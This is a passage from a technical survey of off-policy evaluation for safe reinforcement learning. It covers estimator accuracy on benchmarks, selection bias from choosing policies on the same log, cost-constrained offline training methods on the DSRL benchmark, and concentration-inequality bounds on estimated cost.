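| Learned model | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| InCOPE, one network per domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

In each of the four domains, InCOPE's error was 20% to 67% lower than the best older method's. Importance sampling was the most accurate older method in three domains, but it did poorly on most of DOPE's favourable tasks. As in the Caltech suite, the ranking of methods depends heavily on the problem.

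The network's advantage comes from its training problems, so it depends on how closely those problems resemble the new one. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in the training problems with random numbers, the error became two to six times as large. They also trained a version that received no data from the log. In grid navigation, its error was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the full version on the same test problems, so the log made almost no difference. The log helped much more in vehicle dispatch, where the error was 1.05 without it and 0.32 with it. An estimate that hardly depends on the log can't show that a new environment is more dangerous than the training environments.

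Even an ideal network of this kind can approve an unsafe policy. Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible network returns the average true value of all the training problems that fit its input, weighted by their probability. In the warehouse example, the log can't distinguish environment A, where the policy has a cost of 8, from environment B, where it has a cost of 28. If the training problems contained A and B equally often, the network would return 18. This is below the limit of 25, so the policy would be judged safe in both environments, even though it is unsafe in B.

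### Choosing among estimators

No estimator is the most accurate everywhere, so an evaluator also needs a way to choose one and its settings. Voloshin and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed within an environment, and remark that tuning them is impractical because a log contains nothing to check the result against. One alternative is to combine several estimators. Yu and colleagues tested OPERA, which weights estimators by their apparent errors in resampled data. Its errors in the four domains were close to those of fitted Q-evaluation, even in vehicle dispatch, where importance sampling was more than 20 times as accurate.

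On DOPE's policies and the realistic kind of data, the tournament method of van der Laan and colleagues had an average error of 60% of the range between the worst and best policies, compared with 73% for the simpler squared-difference test.

An error of 0.60 is very large, because always guessing the midpoint of the range would give an error of at most 0.50. The evaluator doesn't know the range in advance, so this isn't a practical alternative, but it shows how little the selected estimates revealed about the level of a policy's value.

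When van der Laan and colleagues increased the validation set from 3,200 steps to 51,200, the average error stayed at 0.60, so random variation in the validation set was not the main cause of the error. Either none of the 60 candidates was accurate, or the log lacked the information needed to recognise an accurate one.

The average error fell to 0.09 in another experiment with the same robots and target policies, where the log had better coverage. Each recorded episode came from one of the robot's eleven target policies, chosen at random, so about one episode in eleven came from the policy being evaluated. On costs from 10 to 60, that would mean an error of 4.5 instead of 30. But a log can contain episodes from the target policy only if someone has already run that policy, and a pre-deployment check is supposed to happen before then.

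### Scores for reward and limits on cost

All these suites score estimates of reward, but they don't test whether the estimates correctly classify policies as within or over a cost limit. The SCOPE-RL library of Kiyohara and colleagues can calculate both error rates for this classification, as well as a safety violation rate for the selected policies. The most important number for a safety check is the false acceptance rate, which is how often off-policy estimates pass policies that exceed the cost limit. No published study appears to have measured it, even in simulation.

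DOPE's rank correlations allow a rough guess at how many unsafe policies would pass. Suppose half of the candidate policies exceed the cost limit, half pass because the estimates have no overall bias, and true and estimated costs follow a joint normal distribution. With a rank correlation of 0.69, about 25% of the unsafe policies would pass. With 0.25, about 42% would pass, compared with 50% by chance. These rates would be higher if the estimates were too low overall. Costs may also be harder to estimate than the rewards in these suites, because a walking robot earns some reward at almost every step, while accidents are rare.

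Researchers could use published data to approximate how often off-policy evaluation passes a policy that violates a constraint. Fu and colleagues released their policies, datasets and estimates, so anyone could set a minimum return and count the policies whose estimated return meets it but whose true return does not. A proper test would need a similar collection for tasks with recorded safety costs.

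The little direct evidence about cost estimates suggests that they can also be too high. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that switches between a policy trained for high reward and one trained for low cost, depending on the estimated cost of their actions. In one experiment, its developers used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate both reward and cost. The cost estimates were often over the limit, so the method repeatedly chose the action with the lowest estimated cost and earned little reward. When the developers used fitted Q-evaluation only for reward and took the cost estimates from the original training method, performance was about as good as without fitted Q-evaluation. They suspect that errors in the fitted Q-evaluation cost estimates caused the problem. The experiment doesn't show how many of the rejected actions were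 safe.

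## Does training and choosing policies on the same data bias the check?

The benchmark suites give each estimator a fixed set of policies to evaluate. In practice, a developer often trains many policies on one log, estimates their costs from the same log, and proposes one with a low estimate. That estimate is more likely than average to be too low, because the policy was chosen for it.

Suppose a developer has twenty candidate policies, each with a true expected cost of 30, and the limit is 25. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 5. A given candidate passes if its estimate is at least 5 too low, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that at least one of the twenty passes is

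1 − 0.84^20 = 0.97

The lowest of the twenty estimates averages about 20.7, well below the limit. The developer might instead choose the passing policy with the highest reward. If reward is unrelated to the errors, that policy's estimated cost averages 22.4, which is still 7.6 too low, because only policies with large errors passed.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose we choose the policy with the lowest estimated cost. Its estimate is no higher than the estimate for the policy with the lowest true cost, and its true cost is no lower. Its error (estimate minus true cost) therefore can't exceed the other policy's error, which averages zero, so the chosen policy's error must average zero or less.

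The effect is largest when the candidates have equal true costs, because then only the errors decide which one is chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) calculates how the effect shrinks as the true costs of three options move apart. If the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate is too low by about 4.2 on average when the true costs are equal, 2.7 when they are 5 apart and 1.0 when they are 10 apart. The original 2006 paper gave 1.1 instead of 2.7 because of a simulation error.

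### Correlated errors

Estimates from the same log usually share some of their errors. For example, if the log contains unusually few accidents, most candidates will look safer than they are. A shared error moves all the estimates together, so it doesn't favor any candidate. The table shows how this affects the twenty policies when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Probability that at least one passes | Average lowest estimate |
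|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 23.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 30.0 |

Choosing among near-copies of one policy therefore adds little bias. But with a correlation of 1, there is a 16% chance that all twenty unsafe policies pass together. A developer might take this agreement as strong evidence of safety, even though all twenty passes come from the same error.

### Searching over policies

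A training algorithm also chooses policies by their estimates, but from far more than twenty. Suppose an episode has 100 decisions with two actions each, and every action has a true cost of 0.3, so every policy has a true cost of 30. If the estimated cost of each action has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total error for any policy fixed in advance has a standard deviation of 5, as before.

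An optimiser can pick the action with the lower estimated cost at every decision. The lower of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low, which is 0.28 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Over 100 decisions, these errors add up to 28 and reduce the chosen policy's estimated cost to about 2 on average, so it passes the check almost every time. The errors of a fixed policy partly cancel, but the optimiser favours underestimates at every decision.

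The bias is usually smaller than this because real actions differ in cost and the errors in their estimates are partly shared. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the bias exists at any fixed sample size, even with an unbiased estimator, and that only a deliberately pessimistic estimator can reduce it. The optimiser also tends to choose actions with little data, because their estimates vary most and so are the most likely to be far too low.

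### Choosing training settings offline

Offline learning algorithms depend heavily on settings such as neural network size and learning rate. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested whether a developer could choose these settings from logged data alone. They trained 256 policies per task on simulated control problems, including a robot arm and a humanoid that sees through a camera. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes to find its true value.

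The policies came from three algorithms. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Critic regularized regression (CRR) also copies them, but favours those with high estimated value. D4PG chooses whatever action its value network rates highest, with nothing to keep it near the data.

The value networks from training overestimated the value of nearly every policy, by the most for D4PG and the least for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies seemed to be the best but were actually the worst.

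Paine and colleagues then evaluated each finished policy with fitted Q-evaluation, using the same data as in training. This greatly reduced the overestimation, probably because the policy no longer changed to exploit the network's errors. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation was still quite low and the estimated values were much too high. In a cost check, the same kind of error would make the policies furthest from the data look safer than they are.

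Paine and colleagues proposed a workflow that ends with live trials of the few highest-ranked policies. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) follows this workflow for policies that decide how long buses wait at stops. It ranks the policies by the average value estimated by the training network, although Paine and colleagues had found this kind of estimate less accurate than fitted Q-evaluation.

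Later results on offline selection are less encouraging. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) trained candidate policies on half of the logged data from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, and used the other half to choose among them (*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*). Neither fitted Q-evaluation nor their own method consistently beat a random choice.

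Liu and colleagues' candidates came from conservative Q-learning, which penalises unfamiliar actions, so caution during training doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. These candidates may also have been harder to tell apart than those of Paine and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues varied only the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty, while Paine and colleagues also varied the learning rate by a factor of 100.

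Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies is as hard as estimating a policy's value. Their proof compares the target policy with an artificial one whose value is known. An evaluator who could reliably pick the better of the two could repeat the comparison with different known values to narrow down the target policy's value. A cost check is one such comparison, with the known cost set to the limit.

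They also point out that most papers on offline reinforcement learning choose settings by running the policies in the environment. The algorithms' published performance therefore often relies on information that a developer with only a log wouldn't have.

### Setting data aside

The usual remedy is to split the log, train and choose the policy on one part, and estimate its cost on the other, so that errors in the held-out part cannot influence the choice. Jiang and Li state that importance sampling and doubly robust estimates require a target policy that does not depend on the episodes used to evaluate it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that hiding the test outcomes from the optimiser is enough to avoid the bias when the evaluation uses importance weights.

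Splitting the log leaves only half the data for training and half for testing. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 on the whole log, it has one of about 7.1 on half. A developer who picks one of the twenty unsafe policies using the first half and tests it once on the second will pass it with probability 0.24. That is far lower than 0.97, but higher than the 0.16 for a single policy fixed in advance and tested on the whole log. A safe policy with a true cost of 20 would pass with probability 0.76 instead of 0.84.

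The loss from splitting the data is worst for rare events. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) considers logs with only a few highly rewarding episodes, which a single split may put entirely in one half. The same can happen with accidents. If a large log contains three, there is a one in eight chance that the held-out half contains none, so that its recorded costs are all zero. Similarly, Van der Laan and colleagues say that an earlier method for choosing among fitted Q-functions can choose badly if the functions differ mainly in rare states that the held-out sample misses.

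*Data-Efficient Pipeline* recommends repeating the random split many times and choosing the algorithm with the best average result. But each split produces a new policy, so the average evaluates the training procedure rather than the policy the developer will run.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) measured this trade-off for one-step decisions about whom to treat under a fixed budget. Splitting the data only for the outcome model while training the policy on all of it, as some analysts do, left the bias in place and gave even more optimistic estimates than doubly robust estimation without the split. Splitting the data for the policy as well reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight settings with known effects. But the resulting estimates were for policies trained on parts of the log, while the final policy would be trained on all of it. The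 final policy could therefore exceed a cost limit of 25 even if the partial policies had an average cost of 20.

### Repeated tests on the same held-out data

The calculation for the twenty policies applies regardless of which data they were trained on. If the developer tests all twenty on the held-out half and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, the full selection effect remains. With a standard deviation of 7.1 and independent errors, at least one unsafe policy would pass more than 99% of the time.

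Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, show how this bias arises in an automated search for training settings. They simulated a recommender system that makes one decision per user, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 held out. The search tried 1,000 combinations of settings and scored each resulting policy on the held-out records with importance sampling, which is unbiased for any single policy.

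The best estimate rose steadily throughout the search. When the behaviour policy was moderately good, the true value hardly changed. When the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, the search started from it and ended with a significantly worse policy, even though the estimates showed a substantial improvement.

A more efficient search could make the bias worse. Saito and Nomura compared random search with an adaptive method that uses earlier scores to decide which settings to try next. The adaptive method found higher estimates but also tried more settings with large overestimates. When the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, random search found policies with higher true values.

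They then changed the search to score policies with a lower confidence bound and to mix each policy with the behaviour policy when the behaviour policy seemed hard to beat. When the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, the lower bound improved the final true value by 1.6% and mixing improved it by 23.6%, so most of the benefit came from staying close to a policy already known to work.

A developer can avoid the problem by dividing the log into three parts: one to train policies, one to choose among them, and one to check the winner once. If the winner fails and the developer revises it and tests it again on the third part, the developer is now using that part for selection too. The first test result can also influence the revision, even if nobody trains on the third part's records.

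An evaluator who tests several candidates can require a larger margin below the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 5. To keep the chance of accepting a policy over the limit to at most 5%, the evaluator must reject any estimate over 16.8. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among twenty candidates below 5%, the evaluator must reject any estimate over 11.0. A policy with a true cost of 15 would pass the first test 64% of the time but the second only 21%. The stricter threshold limits false acceptances even if the errors are correlated, but the developer must fix the twenty candidates before seeing any held-out results.

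### Errors that splitting can't remove

Splitting the log doesn't supply missing data. The warehouse robot's log contains no case of reversing near the loading bay, so neither half does. Suppose a model trained on the first half wrongly predicts that reversing there is safe, so the optimiser produces a policy that does it. A similar model trained on the second half will probably extrapolate the same way, and the check will miss the mistake.

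*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data and random treatment. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits data from randomly assigned doses well, with an average squared error of about 0.003. The optimiser chooses a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 but the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data would be the same, so it would predict the same false benefit.

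A more flexible model can have a similar problem. Developers usually regularise such models, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Lowering an action's estimated cost makes it look safer. Suppose each half of a log has 500 records of one action, with an average cost of 3, and five records of another, with an average cost of 6. A common form of regularisation divides each action's total cost by its number of records plus a constant. With a constant of 10, the estimates are 2.9 and 2.0, so the more dangerous action looks safer in both halves.

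Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no policy could achieve higher employment than random assignment. Evaluation with a predictive model still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee assignment had reported gains of 22% to 75% using this kind of evaluation. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and the developers of one assignment method have since shown that it improves employment, using estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

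Importance sampling on held-out data avoids errors from a predictive model if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known. But if an action is missing from the log, the basic estimate leaves out every episode in which the target policy would take it, which counts those episodes as having zero cost. An optimiser can therefore lower the estimate by choosing unrecorded actions. If a policy takes such actions in half of its episodes, the importance weights will average about 0.5 instead of 1. An evaluator can check this average before looking at the cost estimate.

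## Do policies trained offline to meet a cost limit actually meet it?

Offline algorithms for constrained problems use cost estimates during training as well as in a final check, so errors in the estimates affect the policy they learn. In the main benchmark for these algorithms, four methods that relied on estimated costs exceeded the limit in about two thirds of cases. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 do much better on average, but researchers know this only because they ran the policies in a simulator.

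### The penalty loop

Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q-evaluation as one part of a training loop that many later methods resemble. Each round has these steps:

1. Learn a policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the current penalty.
2. Estimate the policy's reward and cost from the log with fitted Q-evaluation.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the limit, and lower it if the estimate is below.

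The loop stops when, according to the estimates, neither a different penalty nor a different policy would change the combined score by more than a small tolerance.

The result is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. At the start of each episode, the controller picks one policy at random and follows it to the end. A mixture can meet a limit on average cost even if some of its members don't. If the limit is 25, an even mixture of a policy with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 40 meets it, because the average is exactly 25. Le and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants a single policy can pick the one with the best estimates, but this brings back the selection bias described earlier.

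They also prove a bound on how far the mixture's true cost can exceed the limit, assuming adequate coverage and a complete function class. This bound includes the error bound for fitted Q-evaluation, so it is usually far too loose to show that a particular policy meets its limit.

The method worked well in two experiments. The first used a grid with holes, where falling into a hole cost 1 and the limit was 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's cost. With 5,000 recorded episodes, the learned policies met the limit in every test and outperformed the behaviour policy on both reward and cost. The second used a car racing game with images as states and limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The policy broke the braking limit in several early rounds, but the final mixture met both limits. In both experiments, the log came from a competent policy with some random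 actions, so it probably covered the relevant alternatives well.

### How an underestimate changes the policy

Suppose the best policy with a true cost of c has a reward of 20√c, so each additional unit of cost adds less reward than the last. In step 1, the learner maximises 20√c − λc, which gives c = 100/λ². If the cost limit is 25, the correct penalty λ is therefore 2.

Suppose the estimate in step 2 is always half the true cost, and step 3 changes λ by 0.02 times the difference between the estimate and the limit. The table starts from the correct penalty.

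| Round | λ | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 32.7 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 40.2 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 45.7 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 48.5 | 24.2 |

The first policy is safe, but the loop lowers the penalty because the low cost estimate is under the limit. It settles at λ = 1.41, where the true cost is 50 and the estimate is 25. The reward has risen from 100 to 141. A developer who saw only the log would see a better policy with a cost exactly at the limit.

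If the estimates were twice the true cost, the loop would settle at a true cost of 12.5 and a reward of 71, so the policy would be safe but unnecessarily cautious.

The error can't be detected from the penalty alone. If the learner in step 1 also received only half the true cost, the loop would again settle at a true cost of 50, but with a penalty of 2.83, which is higher than the correct one. The worst case is an estimator that gives almost every policy a similar cost below the limit, as some learned models did in DOPE. The penalty then falls to zero and the learner ignores cost.

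Even unbiased cost estimates would not prevent unsafe policies. When reward rises with cost, training pushes the estimated cost up to the limit, which leaves no safety margin. Any underestimate then means the true cost is over the limit, and this would happen for about half of the resulting policies.

### The DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the standard test for these algorithms. It has 38 simulated tasks, including robots that must avoid obstacles or stay below a speed limit, and cars in traffic. The logs contain over 75,000 episodes from policies that other algorithms learned by trial and error under various cost limits. The developers removed near-duplicates so that the remaining episodes covered a wide range of rewards and costs.

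They trained each algorithm on each task with three cost limits and three random seeds, then ran every policy for 20 episodes, so each published figure is an average over 180 episodes. Costs are normalised so that a value above 1 exceeds the cost limit.

The first version of the paper lists 15 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The average cost on these was 3.15 for CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning), 1.54 for COptiDICE and 0.60 for a policy that imitated the safe episodes in the log. The journal version (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers all 21 tasks, and the averages change to 2.79, 2.65 and 0.75. COptiDICE's average rose the most because the added tasks include four in which a robot has to circle inside a restricted area. On those four, COptiDICE's costs were 5.5 to 8.6 times the limit.

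The next table gives the average costs from the journal version and the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a penalty loop to existing offline algorithms. The constrained decision transformer predicts actions from a requested reward and cost, much as a language model predicts words.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | Driving (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
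|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 3.03 | 3.36 | 2.06 | 7 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 31 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 | 3.80 | 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.77 | 8 |

The last four methods, which rely on estimated costs, exceeded the limit in 102 of 152 combinations of method and task, although their developers designed them to meet it. Some of the final cost estimates may also have been over the limit, and the published tables don't list them, so this is not quite a false acceptance rate. The true failure rate for individual policies could also be higher, because each figure averages over three limits. For example, a policy with a cost of 16 under limits of 10, 20 and 40 would have normalised costs of 1.6, 0.8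 and 0.4. Their average is 0.93, which is below 1 even though the policy violates the strictest limit.

CPQ was inconsistent across tasks. Its cost was 12.51 on a task in which a simulated car has to press the right buttons, but averaged only 0.06 on the driving tasks. The driving policies were safe because they did almost nothing useful. Their normalised reward averaged −0.06, slightly below the lowest return on the benchmark's scale.

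Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to errors in estimated cost. The policy takes risks when the estimates are too low, because the penalty becomes negligible, and becomes overly cautious when they are too high. The explanation is plausible, but the tables contain only measured costs, so they don't show how large the errors were.

Errors in cost estimation can't explain all the violations. The circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium are almost the same as those in Bullet-Safety-Gym, except that they have longer episodes and shorter time steps. CPQ's cost for the circling car was 0.33 in Bullet-Safety-Gym but 2.29 and 2.69 in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Costs also rose for imitation of safe episodes, from 0.84 to 1.38 and 3.38, even though imitation doesn't estimate future costs. Small mistakes in copying can also accumulate over a long episode.

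Imitating safe episodes was the most reliable method because it uses the recorded total cost of each episode. But it needs a log with enough safe episodes, and it doesn't distinguish episodes that were safe through skill from those that were safe by luck. If a reckless policy has an accident in half its episodes, the other half are recorded as safe, and a policy that imitates them will take the same risks.

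Liu and colleagues tested something similar by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as having low cost and high reward. CPQ's costs in Safety-Gymnasium rose sharply and its rewards fell. In another test, they removed the best low-cost episodes and kept the high-reward, high-cost ones. Policies trained on the remaining data usually had higher costs on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

All these results depend on training settings that Liu and colleagues chose by running each algorithm's policies in the simulator, because they wanted to measure the best it could do. A developer with only logged data couldn't tune the algorithms this way. The algorithms broke their limits even with this help.

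### An upper bound on cost inside the loop

Lee and colleagues found that a loop based on the plain DICE estimate often produced unsafe policies, so COptiDICE uses a deliberately high estimate of the cost. It reweights the recorded steps to make the estimated cost as large as possible, while keeping the reweighted data within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the original data. The visits must also still satisfy the flow condition.

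In the one-decision vehicle log, the flow condition keeps the share of fast trips at 20%, so the reweighting can raise the estimated cost only by making accidents more common among trips at the same speed. With ε = 0.01, the accident rate of fast trips rises from 30% to 45%, and the target policy's estimated cost rises from 0.25 to 0.37. With a cost limit of 0.30, the penalty could fall under the plain estimate but would rise under the higher one.

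The developer chooses ε, and a larger value makes the policy more cautious. The calculation treats the visit weights as correct, so any error in them carries over to the upper bound. It also can't add events that the log lacks, so a log without accidents still gives an estimated cost of zero.

Lee and colleagues compared the two versions on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, the plain version did better than an optimiser that relied entirely on a learned model, but still wasn't reliably safe. The version with the upper bound kept to the limit much more strictly.

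The difference was clearer when the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11. Like most offline algorithms, the plain version stays close to the data, which here came from an unsafe policy, and it severely exceeded the limit. The version with the upper bound generally met the limit but earned a lower reward when the log was very small.

The results were similar on simulated robots. Even when 80% of the recorded episodes were safe, the plain version often broke the limit, and using the upper bound made violations less common.

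COptiDICE did much worse in DSRL, meeting the limit on only 8 of 38 tasks. Raising the cost estimate protects against violations only if the added margin is larger than the estimate's error, and a margin large enough for one task may be too small for another.

### Repairing the faster DICE variants

Later DICE variants train more stably by dropping part of the gradient. They also avoid a problem in the original method, which can give every action in a state zero weight and so leave the policy undefined there. But Kim and colleagues proved that these variants correct only the choice of actions, not how often the policy visits each state. If this makes the estimated cost too low, a training loop that adjusts the penalty using that estimate will also lower the penalty.

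Kim and colleagues' method, CORSDICE, keeps the fast training and adds a second optimisation, which takes the weights for actions and finds weights for states that satisfy the flow condition. The method multiplies the two sets of weights, and the loop uses the result to estimate cost and adjust the penalty. This repair greatly reduced the errors in estimated return on three simulated robots. DualDICE, which was designed for evaluation, had errors about two to six times as large as CORSDICE's on the same policies.

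CORSDICE met the cost limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, with average costs of 0.71 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.77 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.85 in driving. COptiDICE averaged 1.78, 1.47 and 1.58 in the same experiments. A version of CORSDICE with a diffusion model also met tighter limits on all 26 tasks in a second test.

This is strong evidence that the method can produce safe policies, but weaker evidence that its cost estimates are accurate. The measured cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 on ten of the 38 tasks, and it never exceeded the limit of 1. If costs close to the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all ten falling below it would be about 1 in 1,000. The training settings may have included a margin that happened to suit these tasks, or measured costs may have influenced the choice of settings, as they did in DSRL's own experiments.

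### Training without a separate evaluation

Chemingui and colleagues argue that off-policy evaluation doesn't belong in the loop at all, because it is expensive and its errors can compound from round to round. Their method, O3SRL, chooses from a short list of fixed penalties, such as five values between 0 and 5. Each round has these steps:

1. Draw a penalty at random, using the current probabilities.
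2. Improve the policy slightly with an ordinary offline algorithm, whose reward is the original reward minus the penalty times any cost above the allowed rate.
3. Make the penalty less likely in future if the policy's value under this combined reward is high, and comparatively more likely if it is low.

If a policy exceeds the cost limit, its combined value under a large penalty is low, so the method uses that penalty more often. The combined value replaces the separate cost evaluation, but in step 3 it is still an estimate from the learning algorithm. If that algorithm underestimates cost, the value under a large penalty looks too high and the method uses that penalty less often, so the error has the same direction of effect as in the original loop. The limited choice of penalties at least keeps the method from reacting to every small change in the estimate.

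Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a strict cost limit of 5, and its average cost was within the limit on all of them. They chose to use five penalties after comparing the simulator rewards and costs of versions with two, five and ten on six of these tasks. All three versions met the limit on those six, so the choice affected reward more than safety.

### Pessimistic estimates for each action

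Another response is to make the learned cost estimate pessimistic. CPQ does this by treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous, with the inconsistent results already described. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents a newer method, FOCAL, which instead trains two networks to predict danger and always uses the higher prediction.

The networks predict the worst future violation rather than total cost. A step without cost counts as −1 and a step with any cost as 25, so a prediction of zero or less means the policy should be able to avoid violations from then on. When the policy runs, it generates several actions, 16 in one of the paper's experiments. It discards those with a prediction above zero and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest prediction.

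Taking the higher of two cost predictions helps when the networks make different mistakes. If each network predicted that 20% of dangerous actions were safe, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 4% of those actions. But both networks learn from the same log, so they may extrapolate in the same way where the log lacks data.

The predictions are also optimistic because they are calculated as if, after the current action, the policy will choose roughly the safest of the actions recorded in each state. They therefore estimate whether safe behaviour is still possible, not what the trained policy will do. The paper acknowledges that filtering actions reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

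FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks tested, with limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. The method is designed to avoid every violation, but its driving policies had an average normalised cost of 0.70, or about 3.5 per episode, so they still committed violations while meeting the limit on average.

The table compares methods on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 5. The FOCAL figures come from the FOCAL paper, and the others come from Chemingui and colleagues.

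| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks over the limit, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.46 | 2.03 | 7 |
| CPQ | 0.30 | 0.83 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 8.80 | 7 |
| O3SRL | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0 |
| FOCAL | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0 |

Imitation of safe episodes, the most reliable method in DSRL's original tests, exceeded this stricter limit on seven of the eight tasks. O3SRL and FOCAL were much safer and had higher rewards, so their safety doesn't come from doing nothing. But results for the same method can vary greatly between papers. The FOCAL paper reports an average cost of 5.28 for CPQ on these tasks under the same limit, more than six times the figure in the table.

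### Unsafe policies behind safe averages

A developer deploys one policy, but the published figures for O3SRL and FOCAL are averages over three training runs. In some cases, the standard deviations show that an individual run was unsafe.

On the task in which a drone flies between two boundaries, O3SRL had an average cost of 0.68 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two of the runs must have had costs close to zero and the third a cost of about 2. That third policy had about twice the permitted cost, although the table marks the method as safe on this task.

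The same reasoning applies to FOCAL. On one navigation task, its average cost of 0.65 and standard deviation of 1.10 mean that one policy had a cost of about 1.9. On three other tasks, the averages are between 0.86 and 0.91, with standard deviations large enough that at least one policy must have exceeded the limit. FOCAL therefore produced an unsafe policy on at least four of the 26 tasks, and possibly more, because an average and a standard deviation don't always reveal a violation.

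Twenty episodes per policy are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a policy had a serious accident in one episode out of 100, a test of 20 episodes would include no accidents 82% of the time.

Every measured cost in these studies comes from running the trained policy in a simulator. A developer with only a log can't measure cost this way, and the estimate from the penalty loop is not a substitute. The loop adjusts the policy until its estimated cost reaches the limit, so a final estimate of 25 under a limit of 25 shows mainly that the loop has finished. In the earlier example, the policies with true costs of 25 and 50 would both end training with that estimate.

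## Can a confidence bound turn the estimate into a guarantee?

A confidence bound adds a margin for error to the estimated cost. If someone recorded many logs of the same size and calculated a 95% upper bound from each, the true cost would exceed the bound for at most 5% of the logs. This guarantee depends on assumptions that differ between methods. When a policy makes many decisions, the methods with the weakest assumptions often give margins too wide to be useful.

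The 5% limit applies to the share of logs on which an unsafe policy passes, so the share of accepted policies that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose developers test 1,000 policies, each on its own log, and 900 of them are unsafe. If 5% of the unsafe policies and 20% of the safe ones pass, the developers accept 45 unsafe policies and 20 safe ones. The error rate is within the 5% limit, but 69% of the accepted policies are unsafe.

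### The simplest bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies to n independent numbers between 0 and b. The probability that their average falls below the true mean by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²/b²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin:

t = b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For importance sampling, each number is an episode's total cost multiplied by its weight. Suppose the total cost is between 0 and 1, the largest weight per step is 1.5, and an episode has 20 steps. Then b = 1.5^20, or 3,325. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is

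3,325 × √(3.0 / 20,000) ≈ 41

This bound is useless, because the true cost can't be more than 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 6.6 billion episodes. If the 10,000 episodes had come from the target policy, every weight would be 1 and the margin would be 0.012.

Jiang and Li give a two-sided version, which also guards against estimates that are too high. Its margin here is 45. They say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations instead.

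Hoeffding's margin is so wide partly because it depends on the largest possible value, however rare that value is. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variance V of the recorded values:

t = √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

The second term, which contains the range b, now shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. But in the example, that term alone is 2.9, so the bound would be useless even if the variance were zero.

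### Capping the weighted rewards

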